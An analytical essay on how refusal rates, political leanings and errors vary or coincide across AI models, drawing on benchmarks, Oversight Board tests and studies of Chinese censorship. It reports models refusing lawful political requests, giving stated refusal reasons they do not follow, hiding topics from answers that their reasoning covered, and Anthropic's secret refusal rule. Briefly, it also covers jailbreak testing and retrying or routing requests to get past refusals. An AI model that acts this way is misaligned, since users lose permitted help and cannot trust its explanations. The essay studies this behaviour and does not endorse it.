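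The scores depend partly on which model judges the responses. SpeechMap replaced its judge, GPT-4o, with Grok 4.1 Fast, mainly to cut costs. On a test sample with many difficult cases, most of the candidate judges agreed with GPT-4o on slightly less than 80% of responses. When the new judge relabelled the whole collection, about 5% of the labels changed, mostly into or out of the evasive category. The overall share of complete answers barely changed, but Anthropic's score fell from 42.9 to 39.3, while one older Microsoft model gained more than ten points. The new judge comes from xAI, which competes for first place in the ranking. Still, Anthropic's drop of 3.6 points is small compared with the gap of more than 50 points between its average and the usual score of an xAI model.

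Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues ranked eight models on what they call free-speech culture. The overall score combines their prompt test results with other measures, such as each company's policies and its openness about training.

| Model | Overall score | Points in the prompt test (out of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 65.2% | 16.0 |
| GPT-5 | 60.3% | 12.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.6% | 11.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.4% | 14.6 |
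| Llama 4 | 57.9% | 15.2 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 45.8% | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.5% | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.9% | 8.5 |

The last column is the relevant one for an operator worried about refusals. Mistral's model tied for second in the prompt test but came sixth overall because the company scored nothing for public commitment to free speech or for openness about training. Claude Sonnet 4 came third overall but second to last in the prompt test. DeepSeek's model matched GPT-5 on the prompts, despite scoring about half as much overall. Every model except Qwen3 responded to at least 73% of the prompts, a much narrower spread than in SpeechMap. Each model was tested on only 64 prompts, so small differences between models mean little.

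The policies in the overall score, which belong to the contract layer of a provider's floor, also differ. All the companies except xAI had rules against hate speech, but only Mistral specified exactly which groups its rules protect. An operator that switched companies could therefore gain permission for some content even if the two companies' models behaved alike.

Counting refusals misses models that appear to comply but change the message. The Future of Free Speech's *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025) describes tests at Princeton University in which researchers asked models for social media posts opposing a viewpoint. Some models instead wrote posts supporting it 22% of the time, and a router would pass such posts on as successful answers.

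### Social issues in the summer of 2025

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) ran the same test repeatedly over several months. They asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model to reproduce the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, testing DeepSeek's model in both English and Chinese. The pages are written in a neutral style, so a refusal probably reflects the subject more than the tone.

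Overall refusal rates were low, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, with DeepSeek in between. But DeepSeek's model refused 30.9% of pages on subjects that the Chinese state censors, while GPT-5 refused only 0.4%. An operator with access to both models could have had almost any of these pages repeated. The developer's country clearly matters for this kind of content, although RefusalBench found no sign that it matters for protein design.

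The models refused largely different pages. GPT-4.1 most often refused pages about US political figures, Joe Biden's most of all, while DeepSeek most often refused pages on Chinese topics. However, many of GPT-4.1's refusals may have had little to do with the subject. In 69.8% of them, the model gave the length of the text as a reason, although it repeated hundreds of longer pages.

Some refusal rates changed without any announcement. In the second half of August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals of pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5 began to refuse two pages on abortion that it had previously repeated, and GPT-4.1's refusals on the subject rose soon afterwards. To rule out chance, Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the page "History of abortion" 100 more times. It refused every time, but never refused an unrelated page about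 skilled workers. Texas was passing a law on abortion medication that week, but they could only speculate about a connection.

### Routine questions and plainly harmful ones

Models' refusal rates differ little when a request is clearly harmless. *HealMed* (2026) compared four OpenAI and Google models on 400 open-ended medical questions in each of nine languages. Gemini 3 Flash refused none, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and GPT-4o refused 0.44%. GPT-4o's refusals were mostly in Swahili and Zulu, where it refused 1.5% and 2.0% of questions. A health information service would have little reason to change provider over refusals this rare, except perhaps in those two languages.

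The leading US companies' models also refuse most of the same clearly harmful requests. One of Jordan's ten collections, StrongREJECT, contains 313 such requests. Claude Opus 5 declined 97.1% of them, including filter blocks. In written replies, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 97.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 82.1%. Calculated as for RefusalBench, the share that all three declined is at least 76.6%. An operator with only these three providers would still fail to get answers to most of those requests.

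The agreement is weaker across a wider set of models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 200 harmful prompts through OpenRouter. The share of prompts answered at least in part ranged from 8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 38% for Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on. The subject of the request mattered at least as much as the model. Models declined 95% of requests about violent crime but 47% of those for specialised advice.

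Llama 3.1 8B refused more than any other model in that test, while Llama 3.3 70B refused the least in RefusalBench, though both are open-weight models from Meta. An operator may choose a fallback badly if it relies on the developer's permissive reputation or on how well the model did on another subject.

### Judges, repeated attempts and newer models

Most of these studies use other models to label answers, because people can't label hundreds of thousands of them, and the quality of the labels varies. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge whether a model had complied, and it matched the human label for 95 of 100 answers. In RefusalBench's main test, the three judges all gave different labels for only 2% of answers, and nearly all of those disagreements were about the kind of refusal. But in the smaller test of system prompts, one replacement judge labelled 58.1% of answers as empty or off-topic,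 although many were long and technical. Weidener and colleagues noticed the error and stopped counting that label as a refusal. If they had kept counting it, DeepSeek R1's measured refusal rate without a system prompt would have been 93.3% instead of 15.0%.

Searching for stock refusal phrases is cheaper than using a judge but less accurate. Jordan found that phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from the judges, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers anyway. For Opus 5, phrase matching gave 7.0% instead of 11.5%, because the model tends to refuse in more conversational language. A router that used phrase matching to trigger fallbacks would make the same mistakes.

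An operator could also sometimes get past a refusal by asking the same model again, without needing a second provider. Jordan took the harmless and controversial prompts that each model had refused and sent them to that model four more times. Opus 5 gave a mixture of answers and refusals to 10.1% of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 15.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.9%. These figures are rough, since GPT-5.6 Sol's could be anywhere from 1.1% to 29.1%, depending on how one treats answers the judges disagreed about.

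The RefusalBench table covers only models from May 2026 or earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several generations of models. In SecureBio's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 began to answer many more benign and borderline biology questions within a week. SecureBio used different prompts, so its figures aren't directly comparable with RefusalBench's, but they show that a shared floor calculated from the May results may no longer hold.

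The protein-design firm could instead send 100 of its own typical requests to every model on its list in the same week and have a scientist check the answers. That would show how often the refusals coincide and which models can do the work. If every request got a usable answer from at least one model, the firm could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of its typical requests would get no usable answer from any of them, at least until a provider changed its filter.

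## What models from different providers have in common

A refusal rate measures how often a model declines, not what it writes when it answers, so models with very different refusal rates can have the same political lean. Suppose two models get the same 100 questions about contested policies. The first declines 70 and takes a progressive position in 27 of its 30 answers. The second declines 10 and takes a progressive position in 81 of its 90 answers, which is also 90%. A conservative campaign group that moved from the first model to the second would get 60 more answers, but also 54 more that disagree with it.

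### Political leanings

Models from different providers may have similar political leanings. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 closed and open chat models. On most of the tests, most of the models scored left of centre.

A later study, *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026), found more variety. The researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people and compared how positively each model portrayed them. The portrayals differed between models from Arab countries, China, Russia and the West. American models also differed significantly from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models built for the domestic market differed from those aimed abroad.

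Both results can be true because Rozado's tests compare each model with a fixed centre, while Buyl and colleagues compare the models with one another. Two models can both be left of centre and still assess many public figures differently. An operator with conservative customers might find that every leading model leans away from those customers' views, even though the models differ considerably.

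### The Oversight Board's test

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026, measured both refusals and the content of answers. The Board makes binding decisions about what Meta's Facebook, Instagram and Threads may show. Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, and its Llama 4 Maverick was one of the ten models tested. The Board says that the trustees are separate from Meta and that Meta had no role in the research. The results don't make Llama 4 look good, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

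The other nine models came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In March 2026, the Board gave each model seven types of request. Two asked for critical material, namely a protest flyer and a satirical poem. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether a leader or institution was doing a good job, deserved support or gave people good reasons to protest. The last two asked for a justification of violence against the authorities and a satirical poem depicting or endorsing it.

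The requests covered ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US either lack such laws or rarely enforce them. For each place, the Board named four targets, such as the head of state or the government as a whole, and repeated each request five times. Technical failures reduced the number of responses from a possible 14,000 to 13,524.

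The Board sent every request in English from an Australian internet address, so no local law forbade the criticism. It also turned off the optional content filters on the Google and Microsoft services that hosted the models. The refusals therefore most likely came from the models themselves.

| Type of request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyers and poems | 14% | 34% |
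| Opinions | 41% | 41% |
| Material about violence | 94% | 92% |

Models were more than twice as likely to refuse critical material about the restrictive governments. The legal setting did not significantly change how often they refused opinions or violent material. For flyers and poems, there were large differences between models that the averages do not show.

| Model | Critical material refused, permissive places | Critical material refused, restrictive places |
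|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no flyer or poem, so there was no such request that every model refused. An exile group whose software could fall back on either model would have got every flyer it asked for. The other two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, must have refused roughly 45% and 66% on average to produce the overall figures of 14% and 34%.

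Speech laws may not fully explain the differences in refusal rates. Taiwan protects political criticism, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, with the Claude models refusing most. The restrictive places also differ from the others in ways besides their laws, such as how dangerous it is to protest there, and ten places are too few to separate these influences.

The reasons that models gave for refusing were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey, stating that it couldn't target any political figure, "regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers the Board requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. An operator that believed the stated rule would have concluded that the model was no use for any political campaign.

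Permissive models from different countries sometimes gave the same kind of opinion. Llama 4 Maverick, an American model, and the two Chinese DeepSeek models almost never refused to give one. These three were also the main reason that the models as a group more often denied that there were good reasons to protest against restrictive governments. Llama 4 gave this answer about the authorities in all five restrictive places, and both DeepSeek models always gave it about China's. A protest group could switch from Llama 4 to a DeepSeek model, get answers from both, and still be told that it had no good reason to protest.

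Of the 232 answers that advised against protest in restrictive places, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of such answers about permissive places. Many of these answers may therefore have expressed concern for the user's safety more than approval of the government. The models differed on whether users should support a government. Llama 4 never recommended supporting a restrictive one, while the DeepSeek models treated restrictive and permissive governments much alike.

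### A limit centred on China

Chinese developers' models have an additional limit that protects the Chinese state. To isolate it, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote lawful, non-violent requests from ordinary citizens on 18 policy topics, such as pensions and voter identification. They set each request in China, a foreign democracy and invented towns, changing only the names of two cities and the word for the government.

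| Models | Refused, China | Refused, foreign democracy | Refused, invented towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

For example, Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused for Chinese cities. US models were also more cautious about China, so this tendency isn't unique to Chinese developers. But the US models refused none of the requests about the foreign democracies, which included the United States, so they showed no sign of protecting their own government. The Chinese models were far more protective of their government than of any other.

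The Chinese models also refused requests for help with collective action more often (59.7%) than requests that only expressed a view (32.6%). Among requests that supported the government, they refused 53.7% of those for organising and 23.6% of those for opinions. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models' refusals followed a similar pattern but were less selective, as they still covered about 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anybody.

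Overall refusal rates would not have shown this pattern. Liu and colleagues also compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and US models was 18.4 percentage points larger on the political requests, but with only eight models, a difference this large could easily arise by chance. The difference disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

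Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tested models' knowledge of Chinese politics rather than their willingness to help with activism. They asked nine models from 2023 and 2025 the same 145 questions, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the prompts, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five models from outside China refused more than 2.8%.

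Some answers were also false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. But two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, had rates of about 8%. Some of the errors may have come from ignorance rather than censorship.

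DeepSeek-R1 shows its reasoning before it answers, so readers can see when the reasoning covers a subject that the answer leaves out. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked it in Chinese about 646 topics on which the Chinese authorities had suppressed articles. The API blocked or returned nothing for 12 topics (1.9%). For another 72 (about 11%), which a count of refusals would have missed, the reasoning used at least one of the topic's keywords but the answer used none.

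The keyword test is crude because an answer that discusses the topic in other words also fails it. None of the 20 uncensored comparison topics failed, but a sample that small would contain no failures about one time in ten even if 11% of ordinary answers failed the test. The researchers' other comparison, which covers all the answers, is more convincing. Answers on censored topics kept significantly fewer of the keywords from the reasoning than answers on ordinary topics did.

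Liu and colleagues also found evasion. The Chinese models they tested deflected 23% of political requests made in Chinese, for example by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2% of those made in English. An operator that tested a Chinese model only in English, or counted only open refusals, would underestimate how often the model failed to answer Chinese-speaking users.

### Similar ideas and wording

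Political questions are a special case because some governments regulate the answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for similarities in models' answers to everyday open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 requests from each of 25 models. To compare the answers, they used software that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Two identical texts have a similarity score of 1.

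On average, answers from two different models to the same request had similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.82. Jiang and colleagues reported scores between 0.1 and 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. DeepSeek-V3 was almost as similar to OpenAI's GPT-4o (0.81) as to a model from Alibaba, another Chinese developer (0.82). In descriptions of an iPhone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

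*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that that reference makes models' answers seem more alike than they are. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and some vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore took pairs of answers from the original study that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity score of 0.70 to 0.72. The least similar pairs of models in the original study scored 0.71, so they were about as alike as two answers with different ideas.

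Some excess similarity remained, since 61.2% of pairs in one of the original tests scored above 0.8, compared with between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs. But that test compared answers from the same model, so it is better evidence that individual models give repetitive answers than that different providers' models give similar ones.

The metaphors are more direct evidence that models from different providers resemble each other. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers used a river. Among 43 open-weight models from the original study, the figure was 90.2%. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and no one knows how often they would do so if given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out, but they suspected that AI had written most of the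 answers they collected from paid participants.

Changing the prompt made the answers more varied. When the researchers told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, though the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly. An advertising agency that finds its copy repetitive could try new prompts before paying for a second provider, whose models may well offer the same metaphor. Similar metaphors don't show that the models share values, since people who disagree about politics can all compare time to a river.

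### Shared mistakes

A second model is also less useful as a check if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. For 349 models on a second set of 12,032 questions, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

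On the first set, when two models were both wrong, they agreed only 2.2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, after adjusting for accuracy. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. An operator that chooses the best model from each of three companies may therefore end up with three that tend to make the same errors.

The random baseline may exaggerate the likeness here as well, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose that every model that gets a question wrong picks the most tempting option 75% of the time and each of the other two 12.5% of the time, independently of other models. Two such models would agree on:

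0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² ≈ 0.59

That is almost the observed 60%, without any hidden link between the models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), which tested 72 models, reports a related problem, that models can look alike simply because they all succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. Adjusting for difficulty considerably shrank or even reversed the estimates of excess agreement.

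Other results remain after such a correction. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested ten models on 62 questions and found an average correlation of 0.84 among one group of similarly performing models, after controlling for how all the models did on each question. A correlation of 1 would mean that their scores rose and fell exactly together. The test was too small to settle the dispute.

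Whatever the cause, shared errors limit what an operator gains by combining models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.591, and models from the same family weren't clearly more alike than the rest. If *M* models have errors that correlate at *r*, averaging their answers is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

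M / (1 + (M − 1) × r)

For 30 models, this gives 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.591), or about 1.65, so adding 29 models to the first contributes less than adding one fully independent model would.

The protein-design firm could run into this problem if it accepted a proposed binder because three models had all approved it. It would do better to choose models that have made different mistakes on its past designs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) supports this approach by linking shared failures to how differently two models appear to produce their answers.

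### Possible causes of the likeness

Shared legal pressure is the best-supported explanation for similarities between models, but only for Chinese ones. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and have banned content that harms the nation's image or undermines its unity. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. Pan and Xu found that Chinese models refused far fewer of the 30 less sensitive questions in their set, which brought them closer to the other models. General differences in quality or culture wouldn't explain why the gap narrowed. The version of ChatGLM they tested predates the rules and refused 10% of prompts, while the three later Chinese models refused 32% to 60%. But this comparison rests on a single early model, and ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain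 its lower refusal rate.

Legal pressure explains the Oversight Board's results less well. Google faces the same laws whether it sells Gemini 3 Flash or Gemini 3 Pro, yet Flash refused none of the critical material about restrictive governments and Pro refused 30%. The difference must come from how Google trained the two models.

Overlapping training data is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is only indirect. Developers collect much of the same public text, and a model trained on many reports of people going to prison for insulting the Thai king might learn to treat such insults as dangerous. This would help to explain why American models hesitate over protests in China, although no American law requires them to. The Oversight Board also suggests that weak associations in the training data may explain some of the differences between countries. Pan and Xu found that models refused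 more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if censored Chinese text had influenced them. However, the effect of language was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and other models, so training data can't account for the whole gap. None of these studies tested whether changing a model's training data changed its behaviour.

Models may also become more alike because developers train them on one another's answers, a practice called distillation. It is a standard way to give a cheaper model some of a stronger model's abilities. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models.

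A model trained in this way might pick up the other model's opinions and style along with its abilities. Rozado showed that such copying is possible by using a modest amount of politically slanted text to move a model to a chosen position on the political spectrum. Distillation could also explain the resemblance between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, but so could shared training data, and Jiang and colleagues left the cause open. In Pan and Xu's test, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the Chinese prompts and GPT-4o refused none. If DeepSeek did distil OpenAI's models, this difference shows that a developer can learn from a rival's answers and still add its own limits.

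The evidence is weakest for shared safety datasets, which are public collections of harmful requests that developers can use to teach a model what to refuse. If several developers trained on the same collection, their models would probably refuse many of the same requests. That might partly explain why leading American models decline most of the requests in StrongREJECT, one of the public collections in Jordan's test. But the developers could also have reached similar judgements independently, since few companies want their model to help with violence. Researchers could test this by comparing refusals on a well-known public collection with refusals on equally harmful unpublished requests. If the models agreed much more on the public ones, shared datasets would be a likely cause.

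Models from different providers responded differently to requests for political opinions. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash usually declined to give one, while Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 and the DeepSeek models nearly always complied. The Oversight Board attributes this difference mostly to the developers' own choices. Companies were evidently able to produce the behaviour they wanted, whatever data their models shared.

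### When every system rejects the same person

Similarity between models matters most to people whom every system rejects. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) use the term "outcome homogenisation" for the same people getting the same result from every decision-maker. They were concerned that this would become more common as decision-makers built on the same models or data. A person whom one employer rejects can apply to another, but this helps little if the second employer's software produces the same result.

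Kim and colleagues simulated this with real résumés. Each firm in the simulation used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. An applicant therefore had a 75% chance of rejection at any one firm. If 20 firms made unrelated decisions, the share of applicants whom all of them rejected would be:

0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

The simulation produced about 20%, more than 60 times as many. If all 20 firms had used the same model, they would have rejected the same 75% of applicants, so using different models still helped a lot. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case sensible human recruiters would have rejected them too.

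The effect on applicants also depends on how the job market works. In a second simulation, each firm had one vacancy and each applicant could accept only one job. When all the firms used the same model, successful applicants got jobs they ranked higher, because a few applicants received several offers and could choose among them. But the best-qualified applicants were less likely to find a job.

The Oversight Board's results allow a similar calculation for refusals. For each of nine national leaders, the Board describes how often each of three models refused to write a protest flyer when asked five times.

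| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| King Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Xi Jinping (China) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan (Turkey) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba (Japan) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric (Chile) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump (US) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
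| King Charles III (UK) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all nine leaders, Claude refused 26 of 45 requests, and the other two models refused 11 each. If the refusals were unrelated, all three models would refuse the same request 3.5% of the time (26/45 × 11/45 × 11/45). But the refusals mostly involve the same leaders. For the Thai king, the chance that all three refuse is 1 × 0.8 × 1, or 80%. It is 60% for Xi, 16% for Mohammed bin Salman and zero for the other six. The average over the nine leaders is about 17%, five times the rate for unrelated refusals. Other models would probably show a weaker effect, because the Board singled out these models for treating leaders so differently.

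Critics of the Thai king would therefore gain much less from having three models than the refusal rates suggest, while critics of Donald Trump would need only one model. Adding Grok 4 Fast or Gemini 3 Flash as a fourth would solve the problem, since neither refused any flyer. An operator can add such a model to its router, but a job applicant can't, because the employer chooses the model that reads the résumé.

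## How providers and governments respond when customers can leave

A provider that loses customers because of its limits may loosen them. A government may try to restrict alternatives it considers dangerous. The minimum limits that an operator faces next year, whichever model it uses, therefore depend partly on how companies and officials react to switching now.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how unhappy customers can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). When customers leave without complaining, the company loses money but doesn't learn what went wrong. Complaints explain the problem, but the company can ignore them if customers have nowhere else to go, so the possibility of leaving gives complaints more weight. Exit can also weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and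 the company then hears only from those who care less.

The pressure on an AI provider depends on how its customers leave. If the protein-design firm moved all its work from Claude to another company's model, Anthropic would lose the whole account. If the firm instead used a router to send the other model only the requests Claude declined, Anthropic would lose only business it had already turned away. The firm would also have less reason to complain, since its customers would still get their designs. A filter could therefore annoy many operators for a long time without costing the provider much revenue.

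### Whether competing providers move apart or together

Two well-known economic models make opposite predictions about how suppliers behave when customers can choose among them. In Charles Tiebout's 1956 model, each town offers its own combination of taxes and public services, and households move to the town that suits them. Applied to AI, the model predicts that providers will range from strict to permissive, each with customers who prefer its approach.

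In Harold Hotelling's 1929 model, two shops are on a street, and customers live evenly along it and go to the nearer shop. Suppose the street is a scale of strictness from 0 to 100, with two providers of equal quality and price at 25 and 75. Each gets half the customers. If the permissive provider moves to 45, it is nearer to everybody below 60 and gets 60% of the market. The strict provider can respond by moving inwards too, and neither has a reason to stop until both reach 50. Each then has half the market again, but the average customer is 25 points from the nearest provider instead of 12.5.

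Neither model fits AI providers well.

| Assumption | Model | Fit with AI providers |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can move freely | Tiebout | Good for operators with a router, worse for products tuned to one model |
| Customers know what each supplier offers | Tiebout | Poor, because filters can change without notice |
| There are many suppliers | Tiebout | Good for easy tasks, poor for the hardest |
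| A supplier's choices affect only its own customers | Tiebout | Poor for dangerous requests |
| There are two suppliers, which charge the same | Hotelling | Poor |
| Every customer buys from exactly one supplier | Hotelling | Poor, because operators can combine several or host a model themselves |
| Each supplier has one position | Hotelling | Poor, because providers give some customers exemptions |

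Later economists showed that shops may prefer to stay apart if they can also compete on price, because two identical shops would keep undercutting each other.

For contested but lawful requests, the market fits Tiebout's model better than Hotelling's, since providers differ widely on protein design and controversial speech. The leading American models differ much less on plainly harmful requests, but Hotelling's model explains this poorly. It predicts that providers will move towards what most customers want, and few paying customers want help with a violent crime. Legal risk and similar moral judgements are more likely causes.

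### The weakest-link argument

If one provider's model helps somebody make a biological weapon, customers of every other provider are in danger too. On this basis, according to the weakest-link argument, refusals prevent little harm if at least one capable model will serve the request.

Suppose an attacker can try five equally capable models. Four decline a harmful request 99% of the time and the fifth declines it 10% of the time, independently of one another. The attacker's chance of getting an answer from at least one of them is:

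1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.10 ≈ 0.90

If the fifth model were as strict as the other four, the chance would be only about 5%. The four strict providers' efforts achieve little unless the fifth provider is strict too.

Some evidence supports the argument. In RefusalBench, Mistral Large 3 refused almost none of the openly harmful prompts that stricter models declined. In a commentary on Anthropic's proposals for open-weight models, the law firm Mishcon de Reya considers the company's cybersecurity worries credible but expects sophisticated actors to obtain advanced capabilities even if governments restrict access.

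One reply is that the attacker may not have an equally capable alternative. If the permissive model in the example succeeded in only 20% of its attempts, the attacker's chance would fall from 90% to about 21%. An exercise in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggests how much a strong model can add. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease with Mythos 5's help. Two of the three non-specialist teams produced better plans than any specialist team. Six teams are too few to settle much, but the result is relevant because many attackers also lack specialist knowledge. Repeating the exercise with an open-weight model would show how much of that help is available elsewhere.

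A lead in capability doesn't last. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that Chinese developers can get within a few months of the American frontier by training on American models' answers (distillation). Refusals by the leading model may therefore only delay an attacker. A few months could be enough to fix many software flaws, but Amodei expects defences against a new pandemic virus to take years.

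Providers also respond by making misuse slower and more difficult. Refusals may stop people who would misuse the first model they tried but wouldn't look for a second. They also slow down people who try to trick a strict model into answering. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it conceded that it probably couldn't prevent every such trick, but it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could catch an attacker before they caused harm at scale. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on a bug bounty without finding a universal method, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. These measures don't slow an attacker who goes straight to a permissive model, and several companies rent out open-weight models cheaply.

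Providers can also detect misuse. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. An attacker who tries Claude before moving to another model may leave evidence that investigators can use. But if the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machines from the start, no provider sees the requests.

Liability gives a provider a reason to refuse even when refusing wouldn't prevent the harm. If an attacker used its model, victims might sue, and a court would be unlikely to excuse the provider just because a competitor's model would have helped too. A provider's decision to keep its filter therefore doesn't show that the filter makes anybody safer. Victims would find it harder to sue a developer in another country, so liability may have the least effect on the developer with the weakest safeguards.

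The weakest-link argument can support opposite policies. Someone who accepts it might want strict providers to drop refusals that achieve little, or governments to impose the same restrictions on every capable model. The second policy would have to cover models that anyone can download, which is one reason the argument matters to the dispute over open weights.

### What xAI and Anthropic changed

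xAI loosened a model's limits after public criticism. Grok 4 Fast scored about 78% on SpeechMap's test of controversial speech, well below xAI's other models. After SpeechMap published the result, somebody from xAI asked the project to test the model again. xAI had changed the system prompt that it adds to every request.

| Version of Grok 4 Fast | Complete answers before | Complete answers after |
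|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 77.5% | 94.1% |
| Without reasoning | 77.9% | 97.9% |

SpeechMap called this the project's first major success. In Hirschman's terms it was voice, though a public ranking also makes exit easier by showing customers the alternatives. xAI had little reason to resist, because it could fix the problem without retraining the model and the change restored its reputation for permissiveness. OpenAI and Anthropic ranked near the bottom, but a company that has chosen stricter limits may not see a low score as a fault.

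Anthropic's reversal over Fable 5's hidden limit was also a response to complaints. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original rule, which covered work such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train frontier language models. Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction itself. Its terms already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, and it worried about speeding up developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. The second reason relates to the weakest-link problem, since Anthropic was trying to keep less careful developers from catching up.

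Critics objected to both the secrecy and the restriction. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, said on X that a lab worried about AI speeding up its own development should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it (Fortune, 2026). Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted the visible biology and cybersecurity filters as frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's views, and called the hidden limit the damaging part.

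Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and changed the rule within two days, as an 11 June entry in the system card's changelog confirms. Anthropic now treats a flagged request as openly as one about biology or cybersecurity.

In response to critics, Anthropic made the restriction visible but kept it. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals entirely. Anthropic explained that a visible filter has to be more robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. By that reasoning, customers gained a clear explanation but also got some extra refusals. Two days was too short for many operators to move their products elsewhere, so complaints probably mattered more than lost business. The government's order took Fable 5 off the market the day after the change, so it is impossible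 to tell how many customers would have left over the hidden limit.

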